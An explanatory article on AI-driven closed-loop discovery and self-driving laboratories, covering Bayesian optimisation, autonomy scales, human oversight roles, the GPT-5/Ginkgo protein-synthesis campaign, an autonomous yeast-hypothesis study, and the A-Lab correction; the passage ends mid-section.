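# Automating scientific research with AI: how much human oversight closed-loop discovery needs, and what it could do to the economy

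## What is closed-loop discovery, and how does it work?

Closed-loop discovery is experimental science in which software uses the result of each experiment to choose the next one, with no person in between. In a self-driving laboratory, which works this way, software selects the experiments and robots carry them out and measure them, within a domain that people have set. Most of these laboratories work in chemistry, materials science or biology, on problems such as finding a better recipe for a battery electrolyte or a compound that blocks a parasite's enzyme. A recipe with a handful of ingredients and a few possible temperatures can have thousands of versions. A laboratory can usually try only a small fraction of them, so it matters a lot which ones it picks.

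### One turn of the cycle

Researchers often split the work into four steps: design, make, test and analyse. Suppose a chemist wants to raise a reaction's yield, the amount of product as a percentage of the most the reaction could give. Before the first experiment, people set up the campaign, a series of experiments with one stated objective and one budget. They choose yield as the objective and fix the number of runs. They also list the catalysts, solvents and temperatures that the software may choose from, and rule out combinations that are dangerous or that the equipment can't handle.

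In the design step, software picks one combination from that list. Orchestration software then turns the choice into instrument commands, schedules the machines and checks that the reagents are in stock and the calibration is still valid. Robots make the sample by dispensing, mixing and heating. In the test step, an instrument measures the sample. Analysis software converts the raw signal into a number, here the yield, and stores it with the conditions that produced it. The design software uses this result to update its predictions, and the design step begins again. The loop ends when the yield stops improving or reaches a target, or when the budget runs out.

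*Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division of labour: automated hardware runs the experiments, AI designs them, and orchestration software coordinates the two and manages the data. During a campaign, people mostly restock supplies and deal with breakdowns.

### How the software picks the next experiment

The most common method is Bayesian optimisation. A model predicts the result for every untested option and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and a scoring rule uses those two numbers to rank the options.

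The model is usually a Gaussian process. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) explains it as a probability distribution over possible functions. Each function could be, for example, a curve showing one way yield might depend on temperature. Every measurement makes the curves that pass far from it implausible. The remaining curves agree closely near the temperatures the laboratory has already tried and differ more elsewhere. Their average is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty. The model assumes that similar conditions give similar results.

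One simple scoring rule is

score = mean + κ × uncertainty

where the mean is the predicted result, the uncertainty is its standard deviation, and κ (kappa) is a number that sets how much the software values the unknown. The default in *Exploiting Separability in Multi-Scale Grey-Box Bayesian Optimization* (2026) is κ = 2. Here is how that works for three invented recipes:

| Recipe | Predicted yield (%) | Uncertainty | Score with κ = 2 |
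| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 2 | 64 |
| B | 55 | 8 | 71 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 60 |

The laboratory runs recipe B. Recipe A has the best predicted yield, but its prediction is already fairly certain, so the actual yield is unlikely to be much higher. Recipe C has the most uncertain prediction, but its yield would have to exceed that prediction by a very wide margin to matter.

Which experiment the software runs depends on κ. With κ = 0, it ranks experiments by predicted yield alone and runs A. It switches to B once κ passes about 0.83, and to C once κ passes 7.5. Someone has to choose κ, or choose software with a default value, and that choice in effect sets how much of the budget to gamble.

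Now suppose B gives a yield of 57, and the model narrows its prediction for B to 57 ± 2. B's score drops to 61, so A, still at 64, is the next recipe to test. In a real campaign, the predictions for A and C would probably change too, because a result for one recipe is evidence about similar recipes.

Other rules make the trade-off differently. A popular one, expected improvement, scores each option by how much it should beat the best result so far on average, counting any shortfall as zero. If the best yield so far is 60, the scores are about 0.8 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.1 for C, so this rule also picks B.

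The method can save many experiments. In one campaign that Wakabayashi and Otsuka review, chemists tested 107 of 4,500 possible catalyst formulations and raised the best yield from 71% to 88%, while random sampling reached 75%. But the uncertainty in the score is only the model's estimate. Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn that when a material changes abruptly at a certain temperature or composition, a standard model can smooth over the jump and underestimate the uncertainty near it. The rule also ignores anything outside the objective. If recipe C produced a fascinating by-product but a poor yield, the software would record only the poor yield.

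### What language models add

A Bayesian optimiser uses only the options people listed and the measured results, and it can't read papers. Over the past few years, researchers have added agents to these laboratories. Agents are AI models, usually large language models (the technology behind chatbots), that plan and take a series of actions with tools, including laboratory instruments.

An agent can search the literature before the campaign starts and propose an ingredient that nobody put on the list. Unlike ranking the list, this changes what the optimiser has to search. An agent can also write the protocol, translate it into code for the instruments, and explain in ordinary language what the results seem to mean. The older method, Bayesian optimisation, is still useful because it is better at learning from a few noisy measurements. An agent may propose six new solvents and then let a Bayesian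 optimiser choose the solvent, temperature and concentration.

Language models introduce their own errors, such as invented references and plausible hypotheses with no experimental support. These errors can do more harm in a laboratory than in a chat window, because a wrong command can break equipment or waste scarce material. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, therefore recommend using the language model as a high-level controller that proposes actions, while separate tools check each proposal against the laboratory's constraints, carry it out and log it.

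### Assistants, agents, self-driving laboratories and AI scientists

People use these terms loosely, and the press tends to call all of it an "AI scientist". The computer scientist Ross King (2026) distinguishes four categories in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*.

An AI scientific assistant helps with particular tasks, such as searching the literature or analysing data, under close human direction. An agentic scientific system plans and carries out multi-step research entirely on a computer. It might generate an idea, write and run code to test it, and draft the report. A self-driving laboratory selects, runs and analyses experiments on physical samples in a closed loop, but it may do so without a hypothesis about why one recipe works better than another. King reserves "AI scientist" for a system that also forms hypotheses, designs experiments to distinguish between them, interprets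 the results and revises its hypotheses, with a stated degree of autonomy.

The categories overlap, and a system's name may not match its category. The AI Scientist, a 2024 program, generates machine-learning ideas, runs the code and writes the papers, but King classes it as an agentic system because all of its work happens in software. He also doesn't count AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an AI scientist, because people chose its problem, training data and measure of success. King thinks no existing system matches the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

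### Adam and Eve

King helped build two robots that he considers the ancestors of today's systems. One of them, Adam, began operating at the end of 2005 and studied the genetics of baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) but not which genes encoded them, and Adam's task was to find those genes.

*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how the robot scientist Adam formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. For a given enzyme, the software looked up genes that encode it in other organisms, then searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis of the form "this gene encodes that enzyme". The software then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to deduce that a strain lacking the gene should grow differently when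 given a particular nutrient. Adam's robots grew the strains with and without the nutrient, measured their growth and compared it with that of normal yeast. People supplied only the strains and consumables.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. Researchers checked three of the 12 with conventional experiments by hand, and a literature search turned up supporting evidence for six more. Adam also reached one wrong conclusion, and the reason is instructive. It decided that a gene encoded an enzyme called glutaminase, because the growth experiments came out as predicted. But the gene also plays a part in regulating metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern, and Adam's model of yeast had no way to represent that kind of regulation. More repeats of the experiment wouldn't have helped. (Sparkes and colleagues leave open the possibility that the gene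 does both jobs.)

Eve, the later robot, searched for drugs. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes its three modes. Eve first screened a random part of its compound library against an assay, a quick test of whether a compound does something useful. It then retested the "hits" more carefully to remove false positives. Finally, it fitted a model that predicted a compound's activity from its chemical structure, and used the model to choose the next 64 compounds, favouring those with high predicted activity and high uncertainty. This is the same trade-off as in the example of recipes A, B and C. Eve couldn't synthesise new molecules, so it chose among untested compounds already in its library.

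Eve's best-known finding is that TNP-470, a compound researchers had investigated as a cancer treatment, strongly inhibits an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. The finding came from the screening and retesting modes, which work through a compound library in the conventional way. The case for the closed-loop mode rested instead on an economic model in which choosing compounds intelligently beat testing all of them.

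King considers Adam the forerunner of the AI scientist, because it started from explicit hypotheses, and Eve the forerunner of the self-driving laboratory. He is not a neutral judge of his own robots' historical importance, and other groups had built simple closed loops earlier. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, trace automatic optimisation of chemical reactions back to a robot-arm system of 1988. King's distinction is still useful because testing an explanation requires different checks from optimising a number.

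Eve works in discovery, the earliest stage of drug development, where researchers look for a compound that acts on a disease and improve it until they have a candidate worth developing. They then test the candidate in the laboratory and in animals to see whether it is safe enough to give to people. In Phase I trials, researchers give it to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to study safety and dose. In Phase II, they look for signs that it works in patients with the disease, and in Phase III they test it in larger groups, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, then reviews the evidence and decides whether the company may sell the drug.

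### Levels of autonomy and the place of people

Hung, Yager and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery*, proposed a scale for laboratories from L0 to L5, borrowing the idea from the levels used for self-driving cars. Their scale considers how far a laboratory has automated five things: physical work, data analysis, interpretation, decisions and the communication between steps. King's six levels follow the same progression and spell out what remains for people to do:

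| Level | What the system does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Only the calculations or searches someone asks for | All of the science |
| L1 | One bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task and interpret the result |
| L2 | Several linked tasks; may propose experiments | Control the programme and step in repeatedly |
| L3 | Chooses, runs and analyses experiments in a closed loop | Set the objective, the permitted actions and the limits |
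| L4 | Forms its own sub-questions and hypotheses within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| L5 | Identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Nothing within the discovery process itself |

Whether a system is rated L2 or L3 can depend on mundane tasks. In one study of battery charging, software did all the analysis and decided what to test. Hung and colleagues still rated it L2, because people had to put the cells into the test machine, start and stop the tests, and decide when the experiment was complete.

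There are several such scales, and their numbers don't match. Tobias and Wahab put A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, at Level 4 and write that nobody has reached Level 5. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) lists the same laboratory as an example of Level 5. In *What is an autonomous lab?*, an explainer from the biotechnology company Ginkgo, people at Level 3 still analyse the data and plan every experiment, so there is no closed loop, whereas *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) puts the closed loop at Level 4. A reader therefore learns very little from a press release that says only "Level 4". Autonomy is also separate from quality. King points out that a Level 3 system may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or wrong results.

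Asking whether work would continue if the person in charge went home is often a useful way to tell two kinds of oversight apart. With a human in the loop, the work would stop, because a person must approve a step before it happens. With a human on the loop, it would continue, because the system acts within agreed limits while a person watches and can stop it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate even if the person approves everything without looking.

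The same person can play both roles for different decisions. A laboratory where someone must approve every experiment isn't running a closed loop, but a closed loop can run within a campaign that a person has approved. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a person approves the objective, method, candidate samples and budget once. A chemistry agent then submits runs, analyses the results and remeasures failures by itself. The person keeps a stop button, though it can't interrupt a sample injection already under way.

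## Do AI and robots free scientists from routine work?

In principle, a scientist could approve a campaign on Monday and spend the rest of the week on more interesting work. People who build autonomous laboratories often describe this as the goal. Riddle (2026), in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, reports that they want robots to take over researchers' most laborious and time-consuming tasks. Smith, Wong and colleagues at Ginkgo and OpenAI go further in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They predict that within a few years autonomous laboratories will increasingly replace traditional labwork, leaving scientists free for "harder and more fulfilling work than designing and executing experiments".

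Freeing scientists from pipetting is quite different from freeing them from designing experiments. Hardly anyone would miss pipetting, but many scientists would say that designing experiments is the interesting part of the job. Accounts of what people did in actual research campaigns can help show which tasks have gone away.

### Six rounds with GPT-5

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo announced the results of a campaign to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells. An extract of broken-up bacteria supplies the protein-making machinery. It is mixed with a DNA template for the protein and cheaper ingredients such as salts, sugars and amino acids. The test protein glows, so an instrument can measure how much of it a mixture has made.

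GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, designed plates of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. Software checked every design and rejected those the robots couldn't carry out. The robots mixed the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote a notebook entry interpreting them, and designed more plates. The team completed six rounds in six months.

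The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, from a 2025 preprint by Olsen and colleagues. The cheapest recipe also produced 27% more protein per litre of mixture (3.04 grams against 2.39).

Smith and colleagues count 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates over the six rounds, but their counts for the separate rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues also use these larger totals in their discussion, without reconciling them with the smaller ones. The table uses the counts for each round.

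| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What people changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated stock solutions and tested them by hand |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | No major change reported |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA template and cell extract; gave GPT-5 the rival preprint, web access, a computer, analysis tools and more data |
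| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change reported |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Selected designs with a rubric written by experts |

Smith and colleagues write that people mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents and consumables. The preparation was substantial. The robots put five microlitres of cell extract into every well, or almost a litre over 480 plates. To make the extract, staff had to grow bacteria, wash them three times, freeze them, break them open and spin out the debris.

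Staff also had to fix problems that the robots couldn't. In the first round, copies of the same mixture often gave very different yields, which GPT-5 noted in its notebook entries. Staff diluted some stock solutions so that the dispenser could handle them more accurately, changed others that were forming solids, and checked the results by hand. The typical variation on a plate fell to 17%, from more than 40% on some early plates. GPT-5 also kept suggesting ingredients that weren't on its list. Staff asked it to rank them and bought the ones they could find, though most of the enzymes it suggested weren't for sale.

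The paper has 52 authors. According to its list of contributions, eight people made batches of extract, seven built the DNA template and five prepared stock solutions. Eight loaded and unloaded the robots or did the manual experiments, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. Some people did several of these jobs, and author lists often include people who contributed little. The list also doesn't show how long each person worked. Still, this was a lot of people for a mostly automated experiment.

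Some work did disappear, since nobody had to choose the contents of each well, dispense them, or write up every plate. But OpenAI points out that a robotic laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. The robots made a much larger experiment possible rather than sparing anyone the task of mixing 30,000 recipes, which nobody would have done by hand. The larger experiment needed more extract, more stock solutions and more people to look after it.

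### How much of the gain came from GPT-5?

It's hard to credit GPT-5 with the whole 40% saving. Performance jumped in the fourth round, just after the staff improved the template and the extract. In the same round, GPT-5 got the preprint describing the recipe it was trying to beat, along with the web access and analysis tools. Any of these could have caused much of the jump. To separate their effects, the team would have needed comparison runs, such as the old recipe with the new extract, or a Bayesian optimiser working with the same materials. Smith and colleagues took the old recipe's figures from Olsen and colleagues' paper, so the 40% figure also compares results from two laboratories.

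The published costs allow a rough split. Extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the old recipe, which was 30% extract by volume and contained 8.7 nanomolar DNA. Ginkgo's standard protocol put 25% extract and 5 nanomolar DNA into each reaction, and GPT-5 chose most of the other ingredients. Suppose the new recipe had kept its higher yield and its savings on other ingredients, but had spent as much per litre on extract and DNA as the old one. The old recipe cost $1,676 per litre, of which about $144 went on other ingredients. The new one spent about $79 on them, so the cost per gram would have been

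($1,676 − $144 + $79) ÷ 3.04 ≈ $530

That is a saving of 24% instead of 40%, and the difference comes from amounts that the protocol fixed. The lower figure may slightly understate GPT-5's contribution, because it's harder to get more protein out of less extract, and the new recipe may be why the lower amount was enough. The staff's better extract may also be why.

GPT-5 clearly did some design work. Before it saw the preprint, it had suggested several of the ingredients behind Olsen and colleagues' savings, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA. Costs also fell and yields rose in the fifth round, when the set-up was much the same as in the fourth. I would put more weight on that improvement than on the jump before it, because fewer things changed at once.

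The error rate also calls for caution, because it leaves out designs that the checking software rejected. Smith and colleagues found basic design flaws in only two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 tried to overfill the wells. In the other, a unit conversion error left the wells with only glucose and ribose. But the team had asked for twice as many designs as it needed, because the software rejected some of them. People had written the software's checks, and they tightened them after the two flawed plates got through.

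The headline result also depended on manual work. People tested the best recipes by hand in small tubes, where the $422 recipe reached 3.04 grams per litre. In the robots' plates, it made only 0.29 grams per litre, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. When the team tried another of its top recipes on twelve more proteins, a standard gel test showed only six.

A stronger model than GPT-5 might design better mixtures and need fewer rounds. It still wouldn't be able to wash the bacteria.

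### Nine hypotheses about yeast

While the Ginkgo campaign had one number to improve, a team at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden gave its system the more open task of proposing and testing hypotheses about baker's yeast. The system's laboratory is an updated version of Eve, King's drug-discovery robot, and King is the study's senior author. The university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), describes discoveries made "with minimal human intervention".

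*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that started from about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. A logic program looked for patterns in them, and a statistical model linked the patterns to the levels of amino acids inside yeast cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, and the system picked the highest-scoring ones to test. Language-model agents then drafted several experimental plans for each, chose one and translated it into machine-readable form. Robots grew the yeast and measured the results.

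Most of the hypotheses were that a higher or lower level of some nutrient would make yeast more or less resistant to a particular stress. To test one, the robots added the nutrient and the stress together and measured whether the nutrient built up inside the cells and whether growth changed as predicted. They also tested a second nutrient as a control, to see whether any nutrient would have had the same effect.

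| Nutrient added | Stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | Little change |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | Little change |
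| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No decrease |

Three of the nine predictions about resistance were right, but only the one about arginine and caffeine passed every check. Glutamate made the yeast more sensitive to spermine, as predicted, but didn't build up inside the cells, so the proposed explanation is probably incomplete. Brunnsåker and colleagues count the aminoadipate hypothesis as confirmed, although their results table shows that the level of aminoadipate inside the cells fell when it should have risen. They also warn that aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast, which makes their combined effect harder to interpret.

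One in three is a decent rate for guesses about little-studied interactions. Some of the failures were also informative. Lysine, for example, strongly protected yeast against concentrated sugar, the opposite of the prediction. Another failure led to the aminoadipate hypothesis. When glutamate did not affect formic acid stress as predicted, the software searched the data for compounds associated with better growth and proposed the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock. The last hypothesis in the table needed no new experiment because the system already had the relevant data.

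Here the machines took over part of the intellectual work, at least for simple hypotheses of one form. People prepared stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates between machines, and carried scripts and data between computers that weren't on the same network. They also reviewed each experimental plan for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues think better robots and software could eventually do most of this. More importantly, people had already chosen the organism, the databases, the form a hypothesis could take and the test for deciding whether it was right.

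In the announcement, King and his co-author Ievgeniia Tiukova say they expect that for now such systems will take on routine cycles of hypothesis and experiment, while people set priorities and judge what the results mean.

### Has any system done the whole job?

In July 2026, a month after the yeast paper came out, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) reported in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* that they had found no verified case of an agent making a genuinely new discovery and confirming it by experiment entirely on its own. Their report is a community roadmap with funding from the US Department of Energy, and its contributors mostly want autonomous science to succeed.

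Three kinds of automated system have come close to doing research without people. The AI agents that reason most independently have relied on people to choose the problems and run the physical experiments, including those that designed antibody fragments against the virus that causes COVID-19 and proposed new uses for existing drugs. In at least one celebrated case, the AI had rediscovered a mechanism that a human laboratory already knew about but hadn't published. The laboratories that make materials most independently have had their claims of novelty challenged, including those in A-Lab's 2023 paper, which was later corrected. Systems that complete the whole research cycle without people have done so only in software.

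The yeast study is close to a counterexample. Its system proposed the aminoadipate hypothesis, designed the test and ran it, and Brunnsåker and colleagues say nobody had shown the effect before. Whether it counts depends on how strictly one reads the roadmap's wording. It seems a poor reason to disqualify the study that a person carried a plate across the room, but the aminoadipate level moved in the wrong direction, so the lack of replication by another laboratory is a stronger objection.

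### Fewer experiments or less work?

Supporters of self-driving laboratories often say how many times faster they make research. Usually the number is an acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs ÷ experiments the software needs

Both counts are the number of experiments needed to reach the same performance. If random choices take 60 experiments to reach a yield of 80% and a Bayesian optimiser takes 10, the factor is 6.

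In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found a factor of six, the median of the published results they collected. The factors ranged from 1.3 to 100 and tended to be higher when there were more variables to adjust. Of the 33 factors they list, only seven come from comparisons in which both methods ran new physical experiments. The others come from replaying old data or from simulations.

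The software's measured advantage depends heavily on the reference method, which was most often random sampling, though few chemists choose their experiments at random. In a simulated search for the best temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed 10, a factor of 1.3. That problem had a single variable, which left the software little room to improve on the experts. Shields and colleagues compared software with 50 expert chemists on a problem with ten dimensions. After five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher. By the fifteenth, the software's average was better than theirs, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions in the dataset, which none of the chemists did.

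The factor also depends on the target. Gongora and colleagues used a self-driving laboratory to look for tough printed structures. Their data give a factor of 18 if the target is the best structure that a grid search found, and 56 if it is the best one that the software found.

Even a fair acceleration factor measures the reduction in experiments, not in staff hours. Suppose a campaign takes 100 hours of staff time to set up, and each experiment then takes another half an hour. Staff would work 130 hours for 60 experiments and 105 hours for 10, so cutting the experiments by a factor of six would save only 19% of the labour. The saving would be far larger if a chemist did every experiment by hand and each one took a day. The labour saved by a given acceleration factor therefore depends on how much of the work went into running experiments rather than setting up the campaign.

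Saving experiments is still valuable when the material is scarce. *Accelerating the Development of PLGA In Situ Forming Depots* (2026) covers the design of long-acting injections that release a peptide drug slowly. In simulated campaigns, software called ANDROMEDA 1 used about 7.9 grams of the peptide. That was about a third less than the roughly 11.9 grams used by a conventional experimental plan, the method formulation scientists might actually use. Random search used more than 13 grams. However, the simulations replaced laboratory experiments with a model fitted to earlier ones, so the estimated saving is only as reliable as that model. Using less peptide is also weak evidence that formulation scientists would work fewer hours.

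The GPT-5 campaign tested tens of thousands of mixtures rather than saving experiments. Adesiji and colleagues found that the advantage over random sampling usually peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, because after enough tries even random choices start to find good results. At the campaign's scale, Ginkgo's laboratory relied much more on making each experiment cheap.

### The new routine work

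A-Lab, the robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, runs through the night. Its robots mix powders, bake them and scan the products with X-rays. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the robots can't always recover when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. Work then stops, and a sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

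A student who no longer has to spend the day grinding powders is surely better off in some ways. But being on call at three in the morning is also routine work, and arguably worse, because nobody can plan around it. Sisson reports that the laboratory now iterates about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. That figure describes the pace of experiments, and a faster laboratory can also use up its ingredients faster.

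Much of the other new work comes from getting machines to do things their makers never intended. In A-Lab's early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one instrument so that the robots could start it. At Chalmers, people carried files between computers. At Ginkgo, staff wrote every protocol the robots followed and the software that connected GPT-5 to the laboratory. A team can reuse some of this work in later campaigns, so the labour per campaign should fall if the next problem is similar. If it needs a new instrument or a different kind of sample, someone has to adapt the setup again.

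Automation has taken over some data cleaning, but people still have to do part of it. The yeast system automatically removed outliers, subtracted background readings and smoothed its growth curves, work a student might otherwise have done in a spreadsheet. But someone had to decide in advance what counted as an outlier. At Ginkgo, the unusual readings in the first round were a sign of faulty stock solutions, and people had to inspect the liquids.

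Scientists also have to check what the agents produce. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, write that researchers' role is shifting towards steering and oversight as they delegate literature searches, programming and data analysis. They think agents are most efficient where someone can check the result against a criterion set in advance. Whether a protein glows is easy to check this way, but a suggested explanation for why yeast tolerates formic acid is harder to check, and reviewing it can take up much of the time the agent saved.

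### What researchers want to hand over

Hung and colleagues, who proposed the L0 to L5 scale, also surveyed materials science researchers about automation and received 102 responses. Faster discovery and concern about people's role were both clear themes. Some respondents described projects for which they preferred partial automation to a full self-driving laboratory. People who answer such a survey are probably more interested in automation than most of their colleagues, so their reservations are worth taking seriously.

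Partial automation can also work better than full automation. *Agent-guided epitope excision enables economical de novo binder design* (2026) compares three ways of dividing work between a person and an AI agent when designing proteins that bind to a target. When the person did everything, 5.06% of the designs passed a computer test of whether they were likely to bind. When the person chose which part of the target to aim at, and the agent adjusted the settings and decided how to spend the computing budget, the pass rate rose to 9.33%. This used about 58% of the computing budget. An agent working alone explored more parts of the target but had a lower pass rate than the person and agent together.

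All of these were computer predictions, and the pass rates changed a lot with the scoring settings, so I wouldn't read much into the exact numbers. But the split matches what many researchers seem to want, which is to make the scientific choice themselves and hand over the tedious tuning. It also gives some reason to doubt that designing experiments is a single task that scientists will either keep or lose.

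### Where does the saved time go?

If automation saves a scientist ten hours a week, the scientist might spend them reading papers and developing better ideas, or just as easily on meetings, grant applications or looking after the robots. Sound evidence on this is hard to find. Neither Smith and colleagues nor Brunnsåker and colleagues report how many hours their staff worked or what the staff would have done otherwise.

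In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data in a 2024 working paper on AI in materials science, or in the truthfulness of the research. Journalists and economists had cited the paper widely. In it, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an MIT doctoral student in economics, claimed that materials scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials after the company gave them an AI tool, and that they spent less time coming up with ideas and more time judging the tool's suggestions.

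The paper still turns up in discussions of AI and science, sometimes with a note that its figures are disputed. That note is too weak, because the university itself doesn't trust where the data came from. The figures can't be used even as a rough estimate, as they could if the paper had only an ordinary weakness such as a small sample. Any later forecast that borrows the 44% has the same problem.

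A better study would record how people in many laboratories spend their time before and after automation, and compare them with people in similar laboratories that automate later. It would need to include technicians, software engineers and the graduate students on night call, because a study of senior scientists alone would probably overstate how much time robots save.

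## How reliable are these systems when nobody checks?

An unattended laboratory can go wrong in three ways. A robot can deviate from the software's instructions, the software can misread an instrument's measurement, or the system can draw a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence even when the robot and the reading are both fine. A good log will usually show that a robot skipped a well, but an overconfident conclusion is much harder to notice because its log looks much like that of a sound one.

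### The robot does the wrong thing

When a rack jams in A-Lab, the work stops and somebody gets an email, so the failure is fairly safe. Silent failures are worse, and *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists them among the hazards of biological experiments, along with contamination, sample mix-ups and drifting conditions. Suppose a pipette draws up air because a reagent is running low. The robot completes every movement, the well gets no reagent, and the instrument correctly detects no product. A Bayesian optimiser will then lower its predictions for that recipe and for others like it.

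Something similar happened in the GPT-5 campaign at Ginkgo, where four copies of each mixture revealed the faulty dispensing. With only one copy, the errors would have looked like differences between recipes.

Error counts can miss this kind of failure. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) evaluates MAGI, an agent for drug discovery, and counts an operational error when a tool request visibly fails, such as when a service is down or a job times out. If the agent then fixes the problem without human help, that counts as an autonomous recovery. These counts are a reasonable measure of whether an agent can keep working, but they wouldn't include the pipette full of air, because every command went through.

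### A-Lab's 41 materials

The best-known dispute over a misread measurement concerns A-Lab. In November 2023, its team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had spent 17 days trying to make 58 compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable, and had made 41, which the team described as novel. Software identified the products from X-ray measurements and, when a recipe failed, used those measurements to choose another.

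A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, which depend on how its atoms are arranged. Software can calculate the pattern that a proposed structure should give, then adjust its details until the pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Chemists call this Rietveld refinement. A close match suggests that the measured powder contains the proposed compound.

Two different structures can give nearly the same X-ray pattern. Suppose the calculations predict a compound in which iron and chromium atoms occupy separate, fixed positions. The furnace may instead produce a disordered version, with the two metals distributed at random over those positions. Iron and chromium scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two patterns may differ by only a few faint peaks. The disordered version may also be a material that chemists have known for decades.

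Outside chemists, including Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London, went through the published results and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. As *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises their case, they doubted that automated Rietveld refinement was reliable and pointed out that the work had neglected disorder. (A separate critique by Cheetham and Seshadri concerns GNoME, a large set of crystals predicted by AI, and doesn't address A-Lab's experiments.)

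Both objections take a lot of work to settle. According to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), the only way to judge disorder from powder X-ray data is to fit an ordered and a disordered model and compare them. Checking novelty requires a literature search, because a compound missing from the main database of inorganic crystals can still appear in an old paper. In a later project, Prein and colleagues made 7 of the 16 compounds they had picked from a database, and reported that 6 of the 7 were already known.

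In an *Author Correction* published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound because it had accidentally been included in the software's training data. They re-examined the X-ray patterns of the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36, and judged that X-ray data alone couldn't settle the remaining four.

| | 2023 paper | After the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
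| Compounds attempted | 58 | 57 |
| Compounds made | 41 | 36 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Meaning of "new" | Open to being read as new to science | New to the prediction platform |

The team maintains that the platform reached the right conclusion in those 36 cases and that readers misinterpreted the claim of novelty. The critics got most of what they wanted on novelty. Making materials that are new to the platform's own software is good engineering, but it is a smaller achievement than making dozens of materials new to science in 17 days.

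The correction implies that the data didn't fully support about one in ten of the software's reported successes. This estimate comes from the group that built the laboratory, though reviewers checked the new analysis. It also covers only reported successes, so the 36 out of 40 doesn't include any cases where the laboratory made the right compound but the software failed to recognise it.

The same case contains two of the three failures. Software misjudged some of the X-ray patterns, and people wrote "novel" in the paper, which no X-ray measurement could have justified. A-Lab has since become more cautious about measurement. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), a program called Dara identified the products, and human experts then evaluated its results.

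An earlier *Nature* paper, about a robot that searched for new chemical reactions, also misidentified one of the reaction products. Granda, Donina and colleagues (2019) amended the paper's text and figures in *Author Correction*.

### Conclusions that go too far

*Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, an October 2026 post from Google Research, describes a prototype in which AI agents design molecules, robots test them and the agents learn from the results. The post reports that the system eventually found molecules that bind tightly to cancer targets.

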